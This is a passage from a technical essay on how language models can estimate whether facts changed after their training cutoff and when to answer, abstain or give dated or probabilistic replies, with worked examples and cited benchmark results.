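where e is about 2.718. Suppose that chief executives of companies like Corrick Instruments serve for seven years on average. Six months after the cutoff, the chance that Joan Pickett is still in charge is e^(−0.5/7), or about 93%, which leaves about a 7% chance of a change. If the model is 98% sure that she held the job at the cutoff, the probability that she holds it now is 0.98 × 0.93, or about 91%.

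The table gives the chance of a change for facts with different average durations.

| Average duration | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 4 years | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 7 years | 7% | 13% | 25% |
| 30 years | 2% | 3% | 6% |

A model without a date can average over the lengths of time that may have passed. If that time is between 3 and 18 months, with every length equally likely, the chance that Corrick Instruments has changed its chief executive is about 12%. Using the midpoint, ten and a half months, gives almost the same figure, so the model can make a reasonable estimate without the exact date. The serious error is to assume that no time has passed, which puts the chance of a change at zero.

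The average duration also doesn't have to be exact. If the true figure for chief executives were five years instead of seven, the chance of a change after six months would be 10% instead of 7%, and most people would word the answer the same way. Even the assumption of a constant rate matters little if the model has no information about how long Pickett has been in the job. If companies replace their chief executives every seven years on average, about one in fourteen does so in any half-year, however much individual tenures vary.

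### Where a constant rate fails

The model often has more specific information than the average. If its training text includes an announcement that Pickett will retire in September 2026, her departure is close to certain by that December, whatever the usual length of tenure. The chance of a change can also depend on how long the present situation has lasted. Zhang and Choi say that ignoring this is a weakness of their program, which predicts that a fact will last four years without considering that three may already have passed. They also note that rates can shift over time, as when advances in technology cause the record for the tallest building to be broken more often.

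Assuming a constant rate of change causes the largest errors when terms are fixed. Suppose that Wexcombe elects a mayor every four years and that the sitting mayor keeps the job half the time, so that mayors serve eight years on average. A constant rate gives about a 5% chance of a change in the five months after June 2026. But the town voted in November, so the chance that it chose someone new is 50%. In five months without an election, the chance of a change would be close to zero. The constant rate is therefore wrong for almost every particular month, even though it is right on average over many years. Dhingra and colleagues make a similar point about sport, where the football World Cup takes place every four years and the American basketball championship every year.

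For a scheduled event, the model should therefore start from the scheduled date and estimate separately whether the event took place and how it turned out. On 5 December, Wexcombe has almost certainly voted, because towns seldom postpone elections, but the model may have little evidence about who won. A product launch or the opening of a railway line is less certain to have happened on schedule, because such dates often slip. The model must also check which date matters. If the winner takes office in January, the previous mayor is still the mayor in December, and it would be as wrong to answer that the mayor has changed as to answer that the vote is still to come.

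A person's death is unscheduled, but the risk rises with age, so a model should not apply the same rate to a retired botanist and a student. If the model knows when someone was born, it can use the risk for that person's age.

### Missing memory as evidence

Having no memory of an event can help the model estimate the first factor in the formula, whether the fact was still true at the cutoff. How much this helps depends on how likely the model would be to remember the event if it had happened.

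Suppose there was a 10% chance that Orme died in the year before the cutoff, and that the model would remember the death of someone like him 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such people, 100 died and the model remembers 60 of those deaths. That leaves 40 deaths it doesn't remember, along with 900 people who are alive. If the model has no memory of Orme's death, the chance that he died is therefore 40 out of 940, or about 4%. As a formula, where p is the chance of the event before considering memory and r is the chance of remembering it,

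P(happened, given no memory) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p))

For a former president, the model might remember a death 95% of the time. If it remembers none, the same 10% chance falls to about 0.6%, and the model can say with confidence that the person was alive at the cutoff. If the model would remember the event only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. Recall is this low for many events in obscure places, and for events in the last weeks before the cutoff, which had little coverage in the training data.

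A model cannot remember events from after its cutoff, so the lack of a memory is not evidence about whether Orme died in that period. A model that answers "I have no record of his death" in December, as if this made the death less likely, is using evidence from before July to answer a question about the months since. If Orme's risk of dying stays at 10% a year, there is a further 4% to 5% chance that he died in the five months after the cutoff. The chance that he is alive in December, before taking account of anything the user says, is then about 0.96 × 0.955, or 92%.

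The chance that a model remembers an event varies too much for a developer to use one figure for all models and topics. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested four recent models on 1,300 events from 2023 and 2024 that people had bet on through the prediction market Polymarket. The models could say that they did not remember an event. An answer earned one point for the right outcome with accurate details, half a point if the details contained clear errors, and nothing if the outcome was wrong. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87 depending on the model and topic, and were highest for elections and economics. One model correctly remembered that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy award but dated the ceremony a week late.

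A model can also have false memories. If the model in the example has a false memory of a living person's death 5% of the time, then for every 60 real deaths it recalls, it also recalls 45 that never happened. A memory of Orme's death would then be correct only 57% of the time. Bhaskara and colleagues found that models made poorer forecasts when they had misremembered the outcomes of similar past events, and this association was about three times as strong as the one for past events they could not recall. The false memories may not have caused the poorer forecasts, since gaps in the training data might explain both. Still, the finding suggests that a developer should measure both false and missing memories before relying on this kind of reasoning.

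### How well models forecast events after their cutoff

Base rates don't say who won in Wexcombe. For that, a model without a search tool has to forecast, even though the event lies in the past. Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the model gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a 93% chance that Pickett is still in charge scores 0.005 if she is and 0.865 if she has left. Someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The score depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so results from different sets of questions are not comparable.

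Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions, with no search tool. On the roughly 1,500 questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, a constant forecast, which gave every question the same probability based on how often the answer was yes, scored 0.216 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183. Of the two older Qwen2.5 models, the larger scored 0.210 and the smaller scored 0.234, which was worse than the constant forecast. Three newer Claude models scored between 0.186 and 0.192. Their cutoffs are after June 2025, so they may have learned some of the answers in training, although they did no better than Opus 4.1.

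People do not necessarily do much better than models on hard questions, even when they can look things up. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models with users of the forecasting site Metaculus, counting only forecasts from the first two weeks after each question appeared. On questions from after the models' cutoffs, the models' average score was 0.24 and the human forecasters' was 0.243. Both are close to 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

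*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested much newer models on 287 questions, with forecasts dated 1 July 2026. The questions covered topics such as company earnings, elections, drug approvals and film openings. Each model answered once without tools and again with a search tool that returned only material published before that date. The table shows Brier scores calculated from the paper's reported index.

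| Model | Without tools | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

Search helped every model. On 54 questions that Polymarket also covered, the best models with search did about as well as the market price, while every model without search did worse. How much a model read seemed to matter more than its knowledge from training. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained less from search than most of the others. Most of the models came out after 1 July, but their pre-training data ends before that date, and even the best score without tools is too poor to suggest that any of them had been trained on the outcomes.

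A good Brier score doesn't guarantee that a model's probabilities match how often events happen. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar accuracy, but their expected calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than always forecasting 50%, with or without search. In some cases they found accurate evidence but applied it to the wrong event, for example by using one coin's production timeline to predict another's. A model answering an everyday question could make the same mistake by applying news about one company to another with a similar name.

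*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 multiple-choice questions, provides similar evidence about the value of search. The questions were about events settled between March and September 2026, after the recorded cutoffs of all the models tested. The models could search for material up to the day before each event was settled, and a second model removed results that revealed later information. The main test covered 27 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with three attempts at each question. Scores ranged from 57.7 to 68.7 out of 100, compared with 34.1 for random guessing. GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting scored highest.

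Ma and colleagues gave four models the same questions with different access to search. The models scored between 41 and 45 without search, 56 to 61 with filtered search, and 72 to 73 when the search tool restricted results by date but did not filter their content. Some of the gain from removing the content filter probably came from pages that gave away the answer, although the filter also removed legitimate material. The benchmark doesn't ask for probabilities, so it has no Brier scores and doesn't measure calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answer in all three attempts on 18% of the questions, so a developer can't rely on repeated sampling to identify wrong forecasts.

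Live benchmarks avoid the problem of leaked answers by asking about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is one of the best known. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had a Brier score of 0.096 in its early results, and the general public scored about 0.121. The best models of 2024 scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast. The second score is little evidence of the models' own ability, because *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that access to market prices made every model it tested, from a small untrained one to Claude Opus 4.5, converge on the crowd without reliably beating it.

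Models have improved since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an extrapolation from ForecastBench in which models match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The extrapolation is a straight line through past scores, so it is weak evidence about any particular date. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best model working alone scored 0.095 on 4,974 questions, where lower is better, and a calibrated forecast from an outside source scored 0.076. Combining the two reduced the score to about 0.073, so the model added information that the outside forecast lacked. Training models with rewards for accurate probabilities can also help. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), all the models trained this way had better Brier scores and calibration on 965 new questions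 than the model they started from.

### Why forecasting skill may not carry over to everyday answers

Questions in a forecasting test make it clear that the outcome is uncertain. They name the event, usually give a date by which it will be settled, and require a probability or a choice between possible outcomes. A question like "Who runs Corrick Instruments?" includes none of these cues. The model has to infer without prompting that time has passed and the answer might have changed before it can apply its forecasting skill.

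Pletenev and colleagues' results suggest that models can recognize a changeable fact when asked about it, but are only slightly less sure of themselves when stating one. When the researchers asked whether a question's answer changes over time, the better models were usually right. But when they measured how uncertain eleven of the models were while answering, that uncertainty correlated only weakly with whether the answer changes (between 0.17 and 0.35). Van Adrichem and colleagues found something similar with dates. Models that correctly stated the year given in their prompt often still used tenses that fit an earlier year.

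People bet on events whose outcomes are in doubt, while most everyday questions concern facts that probably haven't changed. Overconfidence about such facts barely raises a model's average Brier score. If 7% of companies have changed their chief executive since the cutoff, a model that always gives the old name with complete certainty has an average score of 0.070. A perfectly calibrated model that gives the old name a 93% chance scores 0.065. This difference is much smaller than the gaps between models on forecasting benchmarks, yet the first model's answers never include a warning that they may be out of date.

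A model that forecasts poorly can still answer everyday questions well. Predicting next quarter's economic growth or a film's opening-weekend revenue is hard even for experts with the latest news. To answer the question about Corrick Instruments well, a model only needs to know that chief executives usually stay for several years and that about five months have passed. It can then estimate that Pickett is probably still there. Whether it should give her name depends on how confident the developer wants the model to be before it answers.

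## Deciding when the model is sure enough to answer

Suppose a model puts the chance that Joan Pickett still runs Corrick Instruments at 91%. If it answers every question of this kind, about one answer in eleven will be wrong, but declining to answer any of them would withhold about ten correct answers for every error avoided. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, so it gives fewer answers and makes fewer errors.

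### Trading answers for accuracy

The idea is older than language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should reject an input instead of guessing what it is. Suppose that a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs a smaller amount, d. A machine that has a probability p of being right expects to lose 1 − p by answering and d by rejecting, so it should answer when

p > 1 − d

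If declining to answer is a fifth as bad as answering wrongly, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, described the choice as a trade-off between risk and coverage. A later paper, *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, defines such a system as a pair of functions. One produces an answer, and the other returns 1 to release the answer or 0 to replace it with "I don't know". Two figures describe the result:

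coverage = answers given / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers / answers given

Suppose that in December 2026 the model from the earlier examples gets 100 questions. Sixty are about stable facts, such as capital cities, and it would answer 57 of them correctly. Forty are about facts that last a year or so, such as an actor's most recent film, and it would answer 24 of those correctly. If it answers everything, 19% of its answers are wrong. If it abstains on the 40 changeable questions, it makes 3 errors in 60 answers, an error rate of 5% at 60% coverage, but it also withholds 24 answers that would have been correct.

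A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage as the model answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. If the model adds the changeable questions in random order, its error rate rises from 5% at 60% coverage to about 14% at 80% and 19% at 100%. Abstaining on 40 questions at random would leave the error rate at about 19%, so selective prediction helps only if the confidence score is lower for wrong answers.

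Chow's rule picks a point on the curve by weighing costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this with setting a limit on risk and answering as many questions as the limit allows. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) takes the second approach for image recognition, with a method that meets the user's chosen risk level with high probability. A limit on overall risk can let through answers about changeable facts that are much riskier than the limit. With a limit of 10%, the model in the example can answer all 60 stable questions and 10 of the changeable ones, because 7 errors in 70 answers is exactly 10%. Those 10 answers each have a 40% chance of being wrong, and they fit within the limit only because the model did well on other people's questions, a problem that a threshold for each answer avoids.

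### Setting the threshold

Researchers who test language models usually express the costs as points. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying all the points by the same positive number does not change the threshold.

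The table gives total scores for the 100 questions in the example.

| Threshold (t) | Penalty for an error | Answering all 100 | Answering only the 60 stable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 81 | 57 |
| 50% | 1 | 62 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | 24 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | −90 | 30 |

The model gets 60% of the changeable questions right, so it gains by answering them only when the threshold is below 60%.

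The choice of t depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. Someone settling an argument about films may be happy with a threshold of 50%, while the factory doctor who asked about blood lead levels needs a much higher one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, and so a threshold of 80%, to test products that answer questions from a company's documents.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

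In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that developers have in effect been using a confidence threshold of zero. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing, however unsure it is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing factual errors.

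*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini first. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, the newer model scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51.

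This kind of grading also encourages stale answers. A model that has no information about who won in Wexcombe scores best by always naming a candidate, and it gains nothing by giving June as the date of its information about Corrick Instruments.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for an error. (They list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious the examiner wants the model to be, and no imperfect model can be best for every penalty. If the penalty is stated, the same model can guess in one test and decline to answer in another. They also want established benchmarks to include these instructions, because developers can ignore a separate test of honesty.

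*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested whether stating a penalty for wrong answers would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice each. A model abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered all four models' accuracy (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who cared about rankings would have rejected it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the method raised every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. It also helped at penalties of 3 and 9.

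### Objections to stating the threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold in ordinary conversation. A model that follows stated thresholds perfectly still needs a default for questions like "Who is the mayor?", and a test that states thresholds doesn't measure that default. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* doesn't tell the products about the penalty, so it measures how cautious they are as sold. Both kinds of test are useful, but the second is closer to what happens when someone asks a model about an event it hasn't seen.

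The scheme also classes every response as a correct answer, an error or an abstention. None of these categories fits a dated answer such as "At the end of June 2026 it was Joan Pickett", which is true even if she has since left.

Without the extra check, all four models in the 2026 test scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts that this ranking is right given the penalties, but points out that it is useless as a measure of what a system can do. It recommends publishing the abstention rate and a score for the model's stated confidence alongside the main result.

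A more serious problem is that many models don't adjust to the threshold. The models in the 2026 test did abstain more as the threshold rose. But *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that 11 leading models hardly ever abstained, whether they were told an error would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, got a similar result with penalties of up to 100. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

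The wording of the instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the reply format rather than to the threshold, but a developer who saw only the 91% rate might have concluded that they were following the threshold.

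Training can make a model abstain more often when the stated confidence threshold is higher. He et al. trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on questions with varying thresholds. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested.

Developers can also have software, rather than the model, decide whether to answer by comparing a confidence score with the threshold. When Wang and colleagues did this with ten models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, every model's score improved at penalties of 10 or more. Yet every score stayed below zero because the models were far too confident, which limits how much a strict rule can help.

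### Measuring confidence

The formula for expected calibration error, which Zhang and Choi calculated from groups of answers with similar confidence, is

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If the model in the example assigns 95% confidence to each of its 100 answers and 81 are correct, the error is 0.14. If it assigns 81% to every answer, the error falls to zero, but the confidence levels still don't show which answers to withhold. If it assigns 95% to the stable facts and 60% to the changeable ones, the error is also zero, and a threshold of 75% separates the two groups.

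Calibration error therefore needs a second measure, as *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The usual one is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Saying 81% every time gives an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, while using 95% and 60% gives 0.77. Kalai and colleagues add that low calibration error doesn't mean few errors, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

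One source for the confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. This takes no extra work if the developer can see the probabilities, but the same answer can be worded in many ways, which divide the probability between them. In a variant called P(True), the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". Post-training can distort such scores. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. After preference optimization, a stage of post-training that teaches a model to favour some responses over others, overconfidence on such questions rose by an average of 9 percentage points in Moon's small models, while accuracy hardly changed.

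Another method is to ask the model how confident it is, which works even when the probabilities are unavailable. The stated confidence tends to be too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested had calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. These were 2025 models, and most of them could not answer the questions, so the errors would be lower on everyday questions. *CalibraRL* (2026) gives an example with a calibration error of 0.318, where many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

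Software can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, as in the test with two SimpleQA answers. This check is good at exposing invented details, such as a birthday that changes with each attempt. It takes more computation, and it misses errors that the model makes every time.

Conformal methods can turn any of these scores into a guarantee. In conformal abstention, the developer collects n calibration questions with known answers and counts how many wrong answers the system would release at each threshold. One common version chooses the lowest threshold for which

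(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable chance of giving a wrong answer. With 100 calibration questions and α set at 6%, the system may release at most five wrong answers, since 6/101 is just under 6%. The guarantee then applies to the next question, provided that it is exchangeable with the calibration questions, which roughly means that it could have come from the same pile.

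The guarantee applies to the error rate across all questions asked, including those on which the system abstains. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that this differs from the error rate among the answers given. A system that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 3 wrong has an error rate of 3% across all questions but 30% among its answers.

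### Training the model or filtering its answers

In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared two ways of getting a model to abstain. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with no search tool, and tested it on 2,000 short factual questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open. At a threshold of t, a correct answer earned 1 − t, an error lost t and an abstention earned nothing, which rescales the rule above. The main tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which appeared in training.

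The first approach used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, to teach the model when to reply "IDK". The researchers tried four versions of this training and ran each three times. The second approach left the model unchanged and filtered its answers. A simple filter used P(True), which the researchers recalibrated on 500 TriviaQA questions. A "learned selector" used a separately trained copy of the model to judge answers. The researchers trained this copy on 8,000 of the original model's answers, four to each of 2,000 questions, each labeled correct or incorrect.

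The table shows averages over the two thresholds, except that the error rate pools all the answers given.

| Method | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA error rate | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
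| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers and the selector released 21%. The selector also ranked answers better, with an AUC of 0.852 versus the filter's 0.779. The researchers recalibrated the simple filter on the same 8,000 answers and its results hardly changed, so the selector's advantage didn't come just from having more labelled examples.

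The reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to tell whether any of the changes to the training helped. The twelve reinforcement learning runs took almost 24 hours of computing, while the three selector runs took less than two. These results are good evidence that a developer should try a selector first, but only weak evidence against training a model to abstain, because the budget was small and all the models were trained from the same starting model.

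The automatic grading was strict. When a person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT, 40 that had been marked wrong were actually right. The researchers deliberately picked a varied sample, so this doesn't give the overall rate of grading mistakes. Correcting those labels hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

On NQ-Open, every method did worse than never answering. The researchers had calibrated the filters on TriviaQA and used them on NQ-Open without adjustment, but a score of 80% on one set of questions may not mean the same thing on another. Some of NQ-Open's reference answers may also be out of date, because people typed its questions into Google some years ago.

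Moon found that calibrating a confidence threshold on questions easier than those the model will face does more harm than calibrating it on harder ones. A P(True) threshold of 75% calibrated on TriviaQA did worse than never answering on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. A threshold calibrated on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA. If developers have to calibrate on questions that differ from those users will ask, harder questions are safer.

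### Why a stale answer passes these checks

The passage of time has a similar effect, even if people keep asking the same questions. Suppose that at its cutoff in June 2026, the model in the example could correctly answer 57 of the 60 stable questions and 38 of the 40 changeable ones. It was 95% confident in every answer and right 95% of the time in both groups, so it was perfectly calibrated. By December, the correct answers to 14 of those 38 questions have changed, which is about the number expected after five and a half months if such facts last a year on average.

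Because the model hasn't changed, it still assigns a high probability to the old answers and reports 95% confidence. Ten queries about an actor's latest film all return the same outdated title. P(True) doesn't help either, because the model checks the answer against the same outdated information. With a threshold of 75%, the model answers all 100 questions and gets 19 wrong.

The conformal guarantee fails too. In June, answering all 100 questions would have produced five wrong answers, so with α at 6% the system could answer everything. In December, 19% of its answers are wrong. The guarantee requires exchangeability, and questions asked in December are not exchangeable with those marked in June.

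A learned selector has the same weakness if its labels date from June, because it learns to accept answers that were right then. If someone labels the same answers again in December, the selector can learn that answers about recent films often fail and answers about capital cities seldom do. But those labels only reflect changes between June and December, so after a year the selector will accept too many answers. It would need the length of the gap as an input and training examples with gaps of different lengths. A developer could get these examples by checking an older model's answers against the facts at several later dates.

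### Adding the chance of change

The simpler solution is to multiply the model's confidence that an answer was true at the cutoff by the chance that it hasn't changed since, as the previous section described. In the example, this lowers the confidence to 0.95 × 0.63, or about 60%, for the changeable questions and leaves it at 95% for the stable ones. A threshold of 75% then makes the model abstain on the 40 changeable questions, which gives the 5% error rate at 60% coverage from the start of this section.

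Real models won't separate the two groups so neatly. Zhang and Choi's correction improved one model's calibration but not its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The correction also depends on good estimates of how long each fact stays true.

Developers should also avoid counting the same change twice. If they calibrate the model on questions graded against today's answers, its confidence already reflects changes up to today. Multiplying that confidence by the chance that the answer has not changed since the cutoff would lower it again and cause over-abstention, in which the model withholds answers it knows. Developers who use this multiplication should calibrate the confidence on questions graded against the answers that were correct at the cutoff.

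With a constant rate of change, the developer can work out how long the model should go on giving an answer. If the model's confidence at the cutoff is c and facts of this kind last T years on average, its confidence falls to the threshold t after

T × ln(c/t) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses c = 98%, the figure for Pickett.

| Average duration of the fact | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 90% |
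|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 4 years | 2 years 8 months | 13 months | 4 months |
| 7 years | 4 years 9 months | 22 months | 7 months |
| 30 years | 20 years | 8 years | 2 years 7 months |

Chief executives serve seven years on average, so a model with a 90% threshold can name Pickett without a caveat until about the start of February 2027, and a model with a 75% threshold can do so until May 2028. The choice of threshold matters much more here than small errors in the estimated average tenure.

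If the prompt doesn't give the date, a model may have to stop answering sooner. In the earlier example, where between 3 and 18 months might have passed, the chance of a new chief executive was about 12%. That puts the model's confidence that Pickett is still chief executive at about 86%, below a 90% threshold. If the prompt gave the date as 5 December 2026, the model could answer.

When a scheduled event could change an answer, a model's confidence in that answer drops on the day of the event. If Wexcombe holds a mayoral election on 3 November and the sitting mayor has an even chance of winning, a model with any confidence threshold above 50% should not name a winner after that date unless it has seen the result. It should apply the threshold to each claim separately, so that it can still say that the town has voted.

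## Choosing between refusal, conditional answers, dated answers and probabilities

A confidence threshold determines whether the model is sure enough to answer, but not how it should word the reply. On 5 December 2026, the model in the example estimates a 91% chance that Joan Pickett still runs Corrick Instruments. It could give her name, give her name with a date, describe two possibilities, state the 91% probability or decline to answer. The best choice depends on what the user will do with the answer and on how people interpret cautious wording.

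### The forms compared

The first section showed the question about Corrick Instruments answered in each form. The table does the same for the other two questions in the example.

| Form | "Who won the election for mayor of Wexcombe?" | "Daniel Orme died in September. How do I write a farewell letter to him?" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | "The town votes on 3 November." | "Daniel Orme is alive." |
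| Refusal | "I can't help with that election." | "I can't help with this." |
| Conditional answer | "If the sitting mayor won, she stays; if she lost, there is a new mayor whose name I don't have." | "If he has died, you could begin with a memory of him." |
| Dated answer | "At the end of June 2026, the vote was still to come." | "At the end of June 2026, he was alive." |
| Probability | "There is about a 50% chance that the sitting mayor won." | "There is about a 92% chance that he is alive." |

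A flat answer states that something is true today. It is the shortest form and leaves the user nothing to interpret, so it is the right form for a question like "What is the capital of Alaska?" But when a flat answer is wrong, nothing in it warns the user. In December, the flat answer about Wexcombe is almost certainly false, because it treats a vote that has already taken place as still to come.

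A refusal makes no claim about the world. It suits questions where the last known fact is no longer useful, such as whether a mountain road is open this morning. For Corrick Instruments, a refusal would withhold a name that is probably right, and for Wexcombe it would leave out that the town has almost certainly voted. The user may also think the topic is forbidden when the model only lacks the information, so a model that refuses should give the reason.

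A conditional answer doesn't say which of its branches is true, so it works well when the user knows which one applies or when both lead to the same advice. Suppose the person asking about Wexcombe wants to object to a planning decision before Christmas, and new mayors take office in January. The model can tell them to write to the sitting mayor whether she won or lost. The conditional answer about Corrick Instruments is weaker because its second branch contains only "someone whose name I don't have". Each added condition also doubles the number of branches. A letter to the company's chief executive, finance director and chair would have eight, because any of the three may have left.

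A dated answer makes a claim about the past, which stays true whatever has happened since. The user gets Pickett's name and can judge how old the information is. This is usually the best form for a fact that changes every few years. It is little help with the Wexcombe vote, because the last known fact is that the vote hadn't happened yet. "Joan Pickett, as of June 2026" is better wording than "It was Joan Pickett", which can suggest that she has left.

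A probability shows users how confident the model is, so they can weigh the risk of an error against their own costs. Suppose someone is about to print programmes naming Pickett as a speaker. A reprint would cost £400, and a phone call to check would take £10 worth of their time. If there is a 9% chance that the name is wrong, printing without checking has an expected cost of £36, so they should call. At 1%, the expected cost would be £4, and they could go ahead. But the 91% for Pickett comes from an average for similar companies and looks more exact than it is. The 50% for Wexcombe is a fair forecast, but it is of little use to someone who could look up the result in a minute.

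All five replies to the third question are bad, and the probability is the worst. The user has said that Orme died and wants help with a letter, not an opinion on whether he is alive. The 92% also leaves out the user's statement, which is the most important evidence. The model should write the letter, and it doesn't need to confirm the death to do so.

### Stating the model's temporal position

A model can also state its temporal position, for example "My information ends in June 2026, and it is probably later than that." This is a claim about the model, so it stays true whatever has happened in Wexcombe. On its own, it amounts to a refusal with a reason, because it doesn't address the question. It is more useful combined with another form of answer.

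In a dated answer, saying when the model's information ends explains the date. A user who reads "Joan Pickett, as of June 2026" may wonder whether something happened in June, and adding "when my information ends" removes that doubt. In a conditional answer, the cutoff shows the user which period to check. "If the company has announced a change since June" is easier to act on than "if things have changed". Beside a probability, the cutoff shows where most of the uncertainty comes from. If the model gives a 9% chance that Pickett has left, most of that is the chance that she left after June.

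For Wexcombe, the combination does better than any single form:

"Wexcombe was due to vote on 3 November, so there should be a result by now, but my information ends in June and I don't know who won."

Here the model abstains only on the winner.

The model should include "probably later" in the statement only if it hasn't been given the current date. If the system prompt gives the date as 5 December 2026, the model should say that its information is five months old. Hedging about a date it has been given makes the model look less informed than it is. The model also doesn't need to repeat the full statement in every reply. After the user has read it once, a short "as of June" is enough for later questions, and a letter to a dead friend shouldn't mention it at all.

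### A choice worked in numbers

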